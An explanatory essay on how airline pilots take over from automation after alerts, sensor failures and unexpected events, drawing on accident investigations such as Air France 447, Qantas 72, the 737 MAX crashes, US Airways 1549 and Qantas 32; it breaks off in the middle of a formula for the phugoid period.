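In this accident, the performance monitor worked as designed, detecting the danger and giving the crew a "degraded performance" alert 1 minute 42 seconds before the stall warning. The recorders show no sign that they took in the alert. They needed to descend, or at least add power, but did neither in time.

The same pilots had coped better with ice on their previous flight, a few hours earlier in the same aircraft. Ice slowed the aircraft to 161 knots, 6 knots below the minimum for its weight, and set off both amber alerts. The crew asked to descend 2,000 feet, and the controller promptly agreed. They descended with the wings level, and the alerts stopped after about two and a half minutes. But they then kept flying in icing conditions with faulty de-icing boots, contrary to the checklist. They may have concluded from that flight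 that the problem was manageable.

CENIPA found a similar pattern across the airline. It analysed 15,365 flights by the airline's ATRs in the year before the accident and found at least one performance alert on 10.9% of them, a higher rate than at other operators of the same model. The alert was "increase speed" on 0.6% of the flights, or about 90. Pilots repeatedly saw these alerts on flights that arrived safely.

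Some of the blue messages were also close to false alarms. Voepass often cruised too high for its aircraft to reach the speed the monitor expected, so the aircraft were 10 knots slow even before they met any ice. A brief rise in drag from wind waves could then trigger the message. The checklist for the message only required crews to monitor the speed and the icing, so a crew that ignored the message would usually have looked the same as one that followed the checklist.

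The chime made things worse because ice detection, a boot fault and both amber alerts all set off the same sound and the same caution light. CENIPA infers that the crew took the chime for another boot fault when "increase speed" appeared, since they reacted by switching off the boots. Radio calls and the approach briefing also took up some of their attention, and personal conversation had distracted them earlier in the flight.

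ICAO's *Ten Reflections for Civil Aviation Authorities Based on the Final Report* (2026) argues that an unusual number of minor alerts is itself a sign of danger, which an airline and its regulator should spot across a fleet. Voepass had the data to do this from a flight-data monitoring programme it had volunteered to run, but the investigators found no evidence that it had systematically used the results to change anything. Brazil's regulator had also sent the airline ten notices about its de-icing systems between 2022 and 2024.

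Voepass was therefore a poor example of how airline crews normally handle ice, and one crash can't show how often pilots ignore these alerts elsewhere. However, the French authority had already reviewed earlier ATR icing events in 2005 and found that some crews hadn't recognised severe icing, while others had chosen to continue through it. In every case it studied, the existing procedures would have kept the flight safe. ATR developed the performance monitor in response, and EASA made it compulsory in 2009. The Voepass crew had the clearer information that the French authority wanted pilots to have, but this didn't prevent the crash.

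### Better alerts or automatic action

CENIPA made four recommendations to EASA, asking it to work with ATR on whether to:

- require an immediate return to 30 knots above the icing bug after a "degraded performance" alert, which the checklist only recommended;
- improve the icing procedures, especially the use of a "low bank" setting that limits the autopilot to gentler turns;
- raise "increase speed" from a caution to a warning, the most urgent level;
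- record more data, including boot failures and each pilot's control inputs.

By the time the final report came out, EASA had certified new monitor software, which ATR released in June 2025. It compares speed with the icing minimum instead of the expected cruise speed, and keeps messages on for 60 seconds so that they flicker less. When ATR ran the accident flight through it, the software produced fewer blue messages and an additional "degraded performance" alert about 27 minutes before the one the crew received. ATR had not yet raised "increase speed" to a warning.

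The earlier alert would probably help more than the stronger one, since "increase speed" came only 13 seconds before the stall warning. But the simulation can't show that this crew would have acted on an earlier alert. They had ignored seven messages by 16:02, although those were silent.

The remaining option is to let the aircraft act by itself. Adding power automatically is the easiest action to justify. The crew left the engines at their cruise setting until the last few seconds, so more power was available, and a false alarm would mainly waste fuel and wear the engines. But the ATR 72-500 would need new equipment to do this. More power also might not be enough, since Voepass's aircraft often had trouble reaching their expected speed at these altitudes even without much ice.

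The autopilot could also limit its bank angle whenever the monitor detects high drag. At 15 degrees of bank, a wing needs only 3.5% more lift than with its wings level, compared with 18% at 32 degrees. The previous flight gives some support for this limit. The aircraft slowed to 10 knots below its speed at the last alert on the accident flight, but its wings were level and its angle of attack reached only 6 degrees. The two flights may have carried different amounts of ice, so the turn may not explain the whole difference. A wider turn takes up more airspace, but in cruise that is usually a minor drawback.

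Automatic descent is harder to justify. It would restore speed, and going low enough would often take the aircraft out of the ice. But a system that descended at the first amber alert would have done so on about 370 of Voepass's flights that year, or roughly one a day. Many of those aircraft really were slow and carrying ice, but the descents would still have been unplanned and through airspace used by other aircraft.

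The controller held flight 2283 at 17,000 feet because one airliner was descending through 14,900 feet less than three miles away and another was about to cross at 15,000. Descending to 16,000 would have kept the flight the normal 1,000 feet above both, and might have given it enough speed to wait for the rest of the descent. A pilot could have arranged this in one radio call, or declared an emergency and let the controller move the other traffic. An autopilot following a fixed rule would need data on both aircraft and, over mountains, the lowest safe altitude.

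Ice can also disable the sensors an automatic recovery would need. On the previous flight, the heating on one angle-of-attack sensor worked only intermittently, and the sensor apparently iced up. The two sensors disagreed, so the computers temporarily switched off the stick shaker and stick pusher. This was sensible, but it removed the stall protection while the aircraft was still collecting ice.

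## Taking over when the automation disconnects or is misled

When the readings an autopilot needs disagree, it disconnects, usually without notice, and the pilots have to fly by hand with some of the same doubtful readings on their screens. In other cases, false readings pass the computers' checks and the automation acts on them, so the pilots have to work out what it is doing and stop it.

### How computers choose between sensors

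An Airbus A330 has three sets of pitot probes and pressure sensors, and each supplies its own air-data unit, which calculates an airspeed. The BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), about the loss of Air France flight 447, explains how the flight-control computers choose between the three speeds:

1. If all three agree, the computers use the median, or middle value.
2. If one differs too much from the other two, they reject it and use the average of the two that remain.
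3. If those two then differ too much from each other, they reject both, because two conflicting readings don't show which is wrong.

At step 3, the computers also change the control law, the rule that converts stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. The normal law includes envelope protection. The alternate law that replaces it has a stall warning but does not prevent a pilot from stalling the aircraft. The autopilot's computers run similar checks, and the autopilot disconnects if fewer than two sources are valid.

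The readings below are invented. The true speed is 272 knots, and the computers reject any reading more than 20 knots from the others.

| Event | Probe A | Probe B | Probe C | What the computers do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three work | 271 | 272 | 274 | Use the median, 272 |
| C ices up | 271 | 272 | 180 | Reject C and use 271.5 |
| B then ices up as well | 271 | 210 | – | Reject A and B, and change the control law |
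| B and C ice up alike | 271 | 181 | 180 | Reject A and use 180.5 |

In the last row, the computers reject the only correct reading. Voting works well against independent faults. If each probe has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a flight, the chance that at least two of the three fail is about 3 × (1/10,000)², or 3 in 100 million. But a cloud of ice crystals reaches all three probes at once, so the failures aren't independent and the real chance is much higher.

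The A330's computers also change the control law if the airspeed they have chosen from the probes' readings falls by more than 30 knots in one second, even if two probes agree. This check catches a sudden shared failure but not a gradual one.

An A320 operated by XL Airways Germany crashed in November 2008 after two of its three angle-of-attack vanes froze at almost the same angle. The median of the three readings stayed near that angle however slowly the aircraft flew. The crew were deliberately slowing down at low altitude to demonstrate the stall protection. It never activated, and all seven people on board died.

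Matching airspeed readings can mislead pilots too. The BEA studied 13 other airspeed failures on A330s and A340s in cruise. In seven, the crew re-engaged an autopilot before the failure was over, and in two of those seven, the two airspeed readings that agreed were both wrong.

### Flying without airspeed

Airbus has a procedure for unreliable airspeed, which pilots begin from memory if the false readings put the flight at risk:

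1. Disconnect the autopilot, autothrust and flight directors, since all of them may be using a false speed.
2. Set a known pitch and thrust. In cruise, this is 5 degrees nose-up with climb thrust.
3. Once the aircraft is stable, look up the pitch and thrust that will keep it level at its weight and altitude.
4. Compare the speed readings to find the faulty source.

The diagnosis comes last because the first two steps are safe without it. Those steps rely on pitch and thrust, which pilots can set without a pitot probe because gyroscopes measure pitch and the speed of the engine fans can be used to set thrust.

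Pitch and thrust are enough because together they determine the speed. Let θ be the pitch angle, α the angle of attack and γ the angle at which the aircraft climbs. In steady flight with the wings level,

γ = θ − α

lift ≈ weight

thrust − drag = weight × sin γ

For a given weight, altitude and flap setting, lift and drag depend only on the angle of attack and the speed. If the pilot fixes the pitch angle θ and the thrust, only the angle of attack and the speed remain unknown, and the equations for lift and thrust determine both. The manufacturer can therefore measure the resulting speeds in test flights and print them in a table.

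The aircraft also corrects small speed errors by itself. If it is flying too slowly for the pitch the pilot is holding, the wing makes too little lift, so the aircraft sinks and picks up speed. If it is too fast, it climbs and slows down. This takes a little while and the resulting speed is only approximate, but that is safe enough in cruise. It is harder to recognise that the airspeed reading is wrong.

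### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet, at night and near thunderstorms. The captain left for a planned rest, with two co-pilots at the controls. Eight minutes later, by 02:10:05, ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes. The probes are heated, but crystals can enter them faster than the heaters can melt them. Such blockages usually clear within a minute or two.

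The table starts when the autopilot disconnected.

| Seconds | Automation and instruments | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Autopilot disconnects; control law changes; aircraft starts rolling to the right | Pilot flying takes over and pulls the stick back and to the left |
| 5 to 8 | Stall warning sounds twice, briefly | Pilot monitoring asks what it is |
| 11 | Displayed speeds are wrong; autothrust is off | Pilot monitoring says they have lost the speeds; nose rises towards 11 degrees |
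| 21 to 31 | Flight directors reappear, showing a climb at 6,000 feet per minute | Pilot monitoring has noticed the climb and asks for a descent; pilot flying lowers the nose somewhat |
| 31 | Left-hand speed is right again, at 223 knots | Aircraft is near 37,000 feet and still climbing |
| 46 | Stall warning starts and sounds for 54 seconds | Pilot flying selects full power and pulls back |
| About 97 | Angle of attack passes 40 degrees; stall warning stops soon after | Captain returns |
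| About 130 | Stall warning starts again | Pilot flying has pushed the nose down |
| 263 | Recording ends as the aircraft hits the sea | – |

All 228 people on board died. The crew had 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnecting and the continuous stall warning. The left-hand speed reading was wrong for only 29 seconds, so it was correct again before the aircraft stalled.

The BEA simulated the flight and found that the changes in pitch came mainly from the pilot flying; the automation didn't command the climb. If he hadn't touched the stick, the aircraft would have rolled slowly to the left, with only small changes in pitch and altitude. He needed to do little more than level the wings.

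Climbing uses up speed. If thrust only balances drag, the speed after climbing a height h is

V₂² = V₁² − 2gh

where V₁ is the starting speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The aircraft was moving through the air at about 461 knots, or 237 metres per second, and it climbed 3,000 feet, or 914 metres. That alone would have cut its speed to about 380 knots. The higher angle of attack also increased drag, which slowed it further.

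The instruments did make the pilots' job harder, in several ways:

- The false speed also affected the altitude calculation, so the right-hand display showed a loss of about 330 feet. The pilot flying may have pulled back partly to regain it.
- In this form of alternate law, the stick controlled roll more directly than usual. He moved it almost from stop to stop, and correcting the roll took up much of his attention.
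- The flight directors reappeared when two speeds agreed, in a mode that showed a climb. Following them would have kept the nose up.
- The automatic trim responded to his nose-up inputs by moving the tailplane from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up, where it stayed.
- The stall warning stopped when all three measured speeds fell below 60 knots, because the computers treat the angle-of-attack vanes as invalid at such low speeds. Pushing the nose down, which was correct, brought the speeds back and restarted the warning.

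The crew never applied the unreliable-airspeed procedure and never said that the aircraft had stalled. The pilot flying kept pulling back for most of the stall, which made recovery impossible. The warning had sounded for 54 seconds before its poor design had any effect, so the design can't explain why he pulled back at the start.

The BEA asked whether another crew would have done the same. In the 13 similar events, every aircraft stayed within its flight envelope, and apart from deliberate descents, altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet. But the recordings and the crews' accounts showed no sign that any crew had used the memory items, and four crews hadn't identified the problem. Stall warnings sounded on nine of the flights, and many crews in such events found them surprising and inconsistent.

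The crews therefore took over successfully in all 13 events, although none followed the procedure written for it. They mostly held a normal cruise attitude or descended. A similar event on a TAM A330 in 2003 came closer to disaster. Both pilots pulled the nose up, which set off the stall warning, then pushed the nose down so hard that the load factor briefly fell to -0.26 g. They recovered within 600 feet.

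### When the computers act on false data

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three air-data units began sending short bursts of false values. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) reports that two minutes later the flight-control computers responded to false angle-of-attack data by pitching the aircraft down, although the other two units were working correctly.

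Voting among the three units should have rejected the false readings, but for angle of attack the computers averaged two units and used the third only as a check. When they detected a spike, they held the last good value for 1.2 seconds. Another spike that arrived just as that period ended got through. The computers then wrongly treated the aircraft as close to a stall, and the envelope protection lowered the nose.

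The command lasted less than two seconds but threw nearly everyone who wasn't wearing a seat belt against the ceiling, as FlightGlobal reported. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were hurt. The captain pulled back on the stick at once, but the aircraft didn't respond until the false command ended. A weaker pitch-down followed nearly three minutes later. The crew received a stream of fault messages and false warnings and couldn't tell which data had caused the dive or whether it would happen again. They diverted and landed at Learmonth.

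Airbus redesigned the calculation. According to Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive*, this was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, and the investigators never established what triggered the spikes. The crew therefore had no earlier case to learn from.

**The two Boeing 737 MAX accidents.** Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft had a system called MCAS, which Boeing added to make the MAX handle more like earlier 737s at high angles of attack. With the flaps up and the autopilot off, MCAS lowered the nose by moving the whole tailplane if the angle of attack was too high.

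The 737 has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. It could move the tailplane by 2.5 degrees in about ten seconds. If the pilot reversed the movement with the electric trim switches, MCAS waited five seconds and, if the sensor still read high, moved the tailplane again.

On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 21 degrees too high after a faulty repair. The stick shaker operated for most of the flight, and the captain's speed and altitude readings differed from the first officer's. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times with the trim switches. He then gave control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short to cancel the nose-down movements, and the aircraft dived into the sea. Boeing hadn't described MCAS in the pilots' manual.

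A crew could stop MCAS by using the cut-out switches to turn off the electric trim, and another crew had done so on the same aircraft the evening before. They had the same false reading and flew on to Jakarta. This is good evidence that a crew could handle the failure without knowing that MCAS existed, but the earlier crew also had a third pilot on the flight deck with no other duties, and the later crew did not.

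The Ethiopian crew knew about MCAS from bulletins issued after the first accident, and they used the cut-out switches within about a minute of the first nose-down command. But the aircraft was already badly out of trim. The engines were still at take-off power, and at that speed the air loads made the manual trim wheel too hard to turn. The crew later turned the electric trim back on, apparently because they needed it, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The NTSB argued that the crew could have recovered by following the existing procedures. That may be right, but those procedures required them to manage speed and trim together while the stick shaker falsely warned of a stall.

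In 2019 the NTSB criticised Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react. Boeing had tested their response to the tailplane moving by itself, but without the other alerts that a failed sensor would cause. A US House committee later reported that Boeing assumed a reaction time of about four seconds, although one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator.

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and switches itself off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more with the flaps up. Comparing two sensors doesn't reveal which one is right, but MCAS can safely switch off because the aircraft flies adequately without it. The new version also acts only once for each high reading, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column.

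On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down in smooth air at 35,000 feet. It lost about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent index of the board's records. Even a small drop can injure people, because anyone not wearing a seat belt leaves the seat when the cabin accelerates downwards faster than gravity.

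The autopilot was on throughout the incident. The BEA's preliminary notice, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, says the aircraft pitched down for four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. This probably happened as control switched between the two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs). The crew could hardly have diagnosed the cause in five seconds, and they didn't need to stop the pitch-down themselves. They diverted to Tampa, where engineers replaced one of the ELACs, according to AirlineGeeks' *A320’s Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025).

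A month later, Airbus said that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls need. On 28 November, European and American regulators issued emergency directives that covered much of the A320 family. Most aircraft only needed to return to earlier software. Castanet's *Airlines adopt software fix for Airbus A320* reported that American Airlines had identified about 340 of its 480 A320-family aircraft for the change and expected it to take about two hours on many of them.

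The cause isn't settled. According to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, the NTSB released a preliminary report on 29 January 2026. NTSB Reports calls the software design only a "possible contributing factor", and its copy of the record lists the investigation as ongoing. The directives were still sensible, because the change was inexpensive and a longer pitch-down could have been far more serious.

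### Surprise

Psychologists distinguish startle from surprise. Startle is a brief physical reflex to something sudden, such as a loud alarm. Surprise comes from a mismatch between what people expect and what happens, and it can last until they work out why. The BEA thought both contributed to the pilot's first control inputs on Air France 447. The autopilot alarm was much more noticeable than the changing speed readings, so the pilots knew they had a problem before they knew it was an airspeed problem.

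In 2013, Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested the effect of surprise by giving 18 airline pilots three emergencies from their regular training: a stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots responded correctly and consistently when the emergencies came in the usual way, but less appropriately and with wide variation when they came unexpectedly. They had practised the responses many times, but had much less practice at recognising when to use them.

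In a 2017 simulator study, Annemarie Landman and colleagues had 20 airline pilots recover from stalls, some expected and some not. When the stall was a surprise, the pilots had more trouble following the recovery steps they had been taught. The study was small, and the pilots knew they were in a simulator, so real emergencies may produce a stronger effect.

The BEA thought surprise could fairly easily explain why the pilot flying Air France 447 first pulled hard on the stick, but not why he kept pulling. It suggested that he may have been concentrating on the roll, or acting on an earlier wish to climb above the cloud. He may also have been overloaded. People doing a demanding visual task can fail to notice a sound, particularly a rare one that seems to contradict what they see, which may be why neither co-pilot mentioned the stall warning.

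### How well manual skill lasts

Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* that skills fade when a machine does the work. Casner, Geven, Recker and Schooler tested this in 2014 with 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, varying the level of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and control of the aircraft were mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as tracking their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments.

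Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying also tended to do worse on these thinking tasks, though this correlation doesn't show that mind-wandering caused their skills to decline. The finding fits Air France 447, where recognising the failure and choosing a response mattered more than precise control.

A larger study was less reassuring about handling skill. Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly chosen airline pilots fly an instrument approach by hand, without flight directors. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, followed the approach path less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying hours did.

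The two results can both be true. Casner's team asked whether pilots could still fly adequately, while Haslbeck and Hoermann measured how closely pilots followed a path, which reveals small losses of skill. An approach also requires finer control than holding 5 degrees of pitch in cruise, so a long-haul pilot may have lost some accuracy but still be able to carry out the unreliable-airspeed procedure.

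Pilots rarely fly by hand at high altitude. In the thin air there, the same stick movement can disturb the flight path more, and the margin before a stall is smaller. According to the BEA, the normal angle of attack at Mach 0.8 is about 1.5 degrees below the angle that triggers the stall warning. Even a pilot who hand-flies every landing may have no practice with margins that small.

### Training since 2009

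All three pilots on Air France 447 had done an unreliable-airspeed exercise in a simulator within the previous year or so, but the BEA pointed to a lack of practice at flying by hand at high altitude. Simulators of the time also couldn't reproduce a full stall accurately. Even the manufacturer's model could reproduce the accident flight only until 02:10:54, three seconds after the continuous stall warning began, because test flights hadn't covered the conditions that followed.

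In 2013, the FAA required US airlines to train pilots in full stalls, recovery from extreme attitudes, and flying by hand without reliable airspeed. The airlines had until March 2019 to comply, partly because many simulators needed better aerodynamic models. European airlines have had to provide upset prevention and recovery training since 2016. Since December 2019, new pilots heading for airline jobs in Europe have also had to practise it in a real aeroplane, which can produce forces that a simulator can't. An international working group described by the BEA wanted training to include surprise, since pilots who know a stall is coming don't practise recognising one.

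Landman and colleagues tested that idea in 2018. Twenty pilots practised dealing with aircraft that had become hard to control. Half met the problems in a predictable order, and the other half in varied, unpredictable scenarios. In a surprise test afterwards, the second group was better at applying what it had learned. This supports unpredictable training, but each group had only ten pilots, and the test came too soon after the practice to show how long the benefit lasts.

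Training seems to work for the situations pilots have practised, and much less reliably for others. In a study published by NASA in 2002, Valerie Gawron tested 40 first-year airline pilots in a jet modified to imitate upsets. The pilots were in five groups with different backgrounds in aerobatics and upset training. All 40 recovered from wind shear, which is a standard part of airline training. But their recoveries from stalls caused by ice were inadequate, and few knew to bank the aircraft to lower a nose that was too high.

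Fatal losses of control are so rare that accident rates cannot yet show whether the new rules prevent crashes. The case for the training is therefore based mainly on simulator results and on the accidents it was designed to prevent.

### What a takeover needs

A pilot who takes over needs enough time, instruments that make the cause of the problem clear, controls that respond, and practice at handling it. The flights compared here lacked different combinations of these.

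| Flight | Time | Readable cause | Working controls | Practised response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 | 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning | Partly: the speeds were visibly wrong, but other alerts competed | Yes, without envelope protection | Rarely at high altitude, or as a surprise |
| Qantas 72 | Under 2 seconds for the first command | No | Not until the command ended | None |
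| Lion Air 610 | Several minutes | No: the manual didn't mention MCAS | Yes, but MCAS kept reversing the corrections | A general one for runaway trim, without the false alerts |
| Ethiopian 302 | About 6 minutes from take-off to impact | Partly: bulletins had described MCAS | Less and less as speed rose | Mostly from written bulletins |
| JetBlue 1230 | 4 to 5 seconds | No | The autopilot recovered by itself | None needed |

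More skilled pilots would have made little difference to the first pitch-down on Qantas 72 or the pitch-down on the JetBlue flight. The nose-down commands ended before anyone could have diagnosed them, so engineers had to fix the software. A pilot's ability to take over is a weak safeguard against any failure that does its damage in a few seconds.

The Air France 447 crew had 46 seconds, which was enough time to set a pitch and thrust but not to work through an unfamiliar problem. Memory items suit an interval that short, if the crew recognise when to use them. The Lion Air crew had longer, but they most needed information that Boeing had and they didn't. More time with the same alerts might not have helped, since the false reading would have kept triggering MCAS until somebody switched off the electric trim.

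## Deciding when no procedure fits

A situation is novel for an airline crew if no checklist fits it, if two checklists call for opposite actions, or if the checklist that fits takes longer than the crew has. A situation is novel for a machine if it requires a goal that nobody gave the machine, or if the inputs fall outside its operational design domain, the stated range of conditions in which engineers designed the system to work and showed that it does.

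An autopilot can keep doing its usual task during an event that is new to the crew. In 2010, an engine on a Qantas A380 burst and damaged about 650 wires, according to the ATSB, Australia's accident investigation bureau. The crew needed about 50 minutes to work through the resulting alerts. Meanwhile, the autopilot flew the aircraft, because holding an altitude was the same task as before. By contrast, pilots routinely avoid thunderstorms, but the flight management system is not designed to keep the aircraft out of bad weather.

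### The FOR-DEC method

Many airlines teach pilots a fixed series of steps for thinking through problems that no checklist covers. The best-known version in Germany is FOR-DEC, which stands for facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution and check. It came from a working group that Lufthansa set up with the German Aerospace Center in 1992. In *FOR-DEC*, Hörmann (1994) presented it as a simple model for training airline pilots' judgement.

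*Decision-Making Tools for Aeronautical Teams* (Soll, Proske and colleagues, 2016) describes a flight on which the method could have helped. On 12 July 2000, Hapag-Lloyd flight 3378 left Crete for Hanover and couldn't retract its landing gear. The crew carried on with the wheels down, which greatly increased the fuel burn, and planned to land at Vienna instead. The last column applies the method to the crew's problem.

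| Step | Question | Applied to flight 3378 |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | What is the matter? | The wheels are stuck down and the aircraft is burning far more fuel than planned |
| Options | What could we do? | Return to Crete, land at an airport on the way, or continue to Vienna |
| Risks and benefits | What speaks for and against each? | Vienna gets the passengers closest to Hanover but leaves the least fuel |
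| Decision | What are we going to do? | Choose one airport and a backup |
| Execution | Who does what, when and how? | One pilot flies while the other tracks the fuel |
| Check | Is everything still all right? | Compare the fuel with the prediction, and reopen the decision if it is low |

The real crew didn't discuss returning to Crete. The co-pilot later calculated that they had less fuel than they thought, but they kept flying towards Vienna until the engines stopped. The captain glided the aircraft to a landing 600 metres short of the runway, and a few people had minor injuries. The co-pilot had in effect done the check, so the method would have helped only if the crew had been willing to act on the result.

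The hyphen in FOR-DEC marks a pause for the crew to ask, before deciding, whether they have missed anything. Soll and colleagues found that pilots had largely dropped this pause, and proposed replacing the hyphen with an exclamation mark. Luxair, a Luxembourg airline, replaced the hyphen with an "e" for experience and the question "Have we seen this before?"

FOR-DEC takes time, so it suits a stuck landing gear better than a fire. Soll and colleagues surveyed 14 German-speaking pilots, all of whom said they had used it successfully. Eight said it was useful when there was enough time, and ten wanted a shorter version for urgent situations. One instructor complained that pilots use it to justify a decision they have already made. The method is sensible, but the evidence for it is mostly pilots' opinions. The survey was small, and Soll and colleagues knew of no study that had tested any such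 method in everyday flying.

### US Airways flight 1549

On 15 January 2009, an A320 with 155 people on board took off from LaGuardia Airport in New York and flew into a flock of Canada geese. Both engines lost almost all their thrust. About three and a half minutes later, the captain landed the aircraft on the Hudson River. Everyone survived, though five people had serious injuries.

The crew of Flight 1549 had a checklist for losing both engines, but Airbus had written it for failures above 20,000 feet. According to the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), this was because airliners spend most of their time at high altitude. Flight 1549 never got much above 3,000 feet. The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds on engines that were too badly damaged to restart, and the crew never reached the part of the three-page checklist about landing on water.

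Right after the bird strike, the captain started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity, out of checklist order. The crew never got to that item on the checklist. Starting the unit early kept the flight-control computers in their normal law, with envelope protection working.

He also had to choose where to land. The aircraft was about 4.5 miles from the nearer end of one LaGuardia runway and 9.5 miles from Teterboro Airport in New Jersey. NTSB investigators later had pilots try to reach both airports in an Airbus engineering simulator, and discarded five of the 20 runs because of bad data or simulator faults.

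| Runway | When the pilot turned back | Runs | Safe landings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia 22 | Immediately | 6 | 2 |
| LaGuardia 13 | Immediately | 7 | 5 |
| Teterboro 19 | Immediately | 2 | 1 |
| LaGuardia 13 | After 35 seconds | 1 | 0 |

The pilots who turned immediately landed safely in 8 of 15 runs (53%), but they had been fully briefed on what was about to happen. The real crew first had to work out how much thrust they had lost and what to do about it, and the investigators allowed 35 seconds for that.

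One failed run can't establish the chance of success after a delay. A manoeuvre that works half the time will also fail half the time on a single attempt. The flight data give a better reason to think the delay mattered. In the 40 seconds after its highest point, the aircraft fell from 3,060 feet to 1,650 while speeding up from 185 to 210 knots. By the energy formula used for Air France 447, the extra speed accounts for about 440 feet of that loss:

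(108² − 95²) ÷ (2 × 9.81) ≈ 135 metres

The aircraft lost the other 970 feet or so, almost a third of its starting height, to drag. At about 200 knots, it also covered nearly two nautical miles every 35 seconds, and until the crew chose an airport, that distance might not have brought them any closer to one.

The NTSB concluded that landing in the river gave the people on Flight 1549 the best chance of survival. Airbus also considered it the right decision, although it thought a return to LaGuardia's runway 13 was technically feasible. MPR News' *A final look at Flight 1549* (2010) reported that simulator tests showed the captain could have made it back safely, but it left out the delay before he could have turned. Even with an immediate turn, nearly half of such attempts would have failed at the simulator pilots' success rate, in or around a densely populated city. The captain told investigators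 that turning towards LaGuardia would have been "an irrevocable choice".

A computer might have made the decision sooner. In *Flight Trajectory Planning for Fixed-Wing Aircraft in Loss of Thrust Emergencies*, Paul, Hole, Zytek and Varela (2017) used this accident to test software that calculates glide paths to a runway. The software could still find a path 28 seconds after the bird strike, or 36 seconds after it if they assumed the aircraft glided better. This suggests that a crew with this software would have had a real chance of getting back if they had trusted it and turned almost at once. It would have helped less if the crew had needed the full 35 seconds to accept that the engines had failed.

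The captain believed he was holding the best gliding speed, but the aircraft was slower than that for most of the descent. In the last 200 feet it was 15 to 19 knots below the lowest speed a crew can normally select. This left little extra lift for slowing the descent, so the aircraft hit the water hard enough to damage the fuselage. The ground-proximity alerts suppressed a low-speed warning that might have helped. In the final seconds, the envelope protection software reduced the captain's nose-up commands as the wing neared its limit, so he and the software shared control of the touchdown.

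The investigators also had pilots try 12 ditchings in the simulator. In 11 of them, the aircraft hit the water at a steeper angle than the half a degree used to certify the design, so the captain was not alone in missing that target. The simulator trials are better evidence for the decision than the number of survivors, because the passengers were also lucky to come down near a ferry terminal, and the first ferry reached them in about four minutes.

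### Qantas flight 32

On 4 November 2010, an Airbus A380 with 469 people on board was climbing out of Singapore when a turbine disc in one of its four engines burst. Fragments went through the left wing and cut wiring to the hydraulics, brakes, flight controls and fuel system. The captain immediately set the autopilot to hold altitude and heading. Autothrust no longer worked, so he set the power by hand.

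The alerting system then listed one fault after another, with steps for dealing with each. The crew discussed returning at once, climbing or holding. Because the aircraft was controllable and had plenty of fuel, they decided to hold within 30 nautical miles of the airport while they worked through the list. They kept reviewing that decision and the remaining fuel, as the last step of FOR-DEC requires.

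The crew didn't follow every instruction. Some alerts concerned the fuel system, and the crew chose not to transfer any more fuel between tanks because they couldn't be sure the system was intact. The second officer went into the cabin to look at the damage. A passenger who was also a Qantas pilot pointed out a fuel leak on the seat-back screen, which showed the view from a camera on the tail. From the lower deck, the second officer saw a trail of fuel about half a metre wide coming from under the wing.

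Before leaving the holding pattern, the captain disconnected the autopilot and tested how the aircraft handled. He repeated the checks each time the crew extended the flaps or landing gear. If extending them had made the aircraft hard to control, the crew would have found out while it was still high enough to recover.

The crew also had trouble calculating how much runway they needed, because their landing software worked poorly with so many failures at once. They couldn't dump fuel, so the aircraft was about 41 tonnes over its maximum landing weight. They eventually calculated that it could stop on the runway, but the captain warned the cabin crew that it might still run off the end. The aircraft stopped with about 150 metres of runway left.

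On the ground, fuel was leaking on the left side, one brake had reached 900°C, and an engine on that side wouldn't shut down. The escape slides would have emptied the aircraft quickly, but passengers often get hurt on them, and some could have walked near the fuel and the running engine. Firefighters had covered the fuel with foam, so the crew decided to wait for stairs and use one door on the right. They kept cabin crew at the other doors, ready to release the slides if a fire started. The last passengers left about two hours after landing, and nobody was hurt.

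The ATSB found that the crew had managed the event competently. It also found that there had been a brief fire inside the fuel tank. The crew had good reasons for holding, but they didn't know that holding was safe partly because conditions in the tank couldn't sustain a fire.

This performance was the work of five pilots rather than the usual two. The extra pilots were on the flight deck because one captain was being trained to check other captains and another was supervising him. Together, the five had more than 72,000 hours of flying experience. While the captain flew, one could inspect the cabin and others could help with the alerts.

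### United Airlines flight 232

On 19 July 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 burst in cruise and disabled all three hydraulic systems. The pilots could no longer move the elevators, ailerons or rudder. The crew's only effective controls were the throttles of the two remaining engines, one under each wing.

More power on both engines makes such an aircraft climb, and more power on one side turns it towards the other side. *Development and Flight Test of an Emergency Flight Control System* (Burcham, Burken and colleagues, 1997) reports that the damage kept pulling the aircraft to one side, so the crew needed about twice as much thrust on the right as on the left to keep the wings level.

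Controlling the pitch was even harder. When the nose drops, the aircraft speeds up, the extra lift brings the nose back up, and the aircraft climbs and slows until the nose drops again. Engineers call this slow oscillation a phugoid. A simple estimate of its period is

period ≈ √2 × π × V ÷ g

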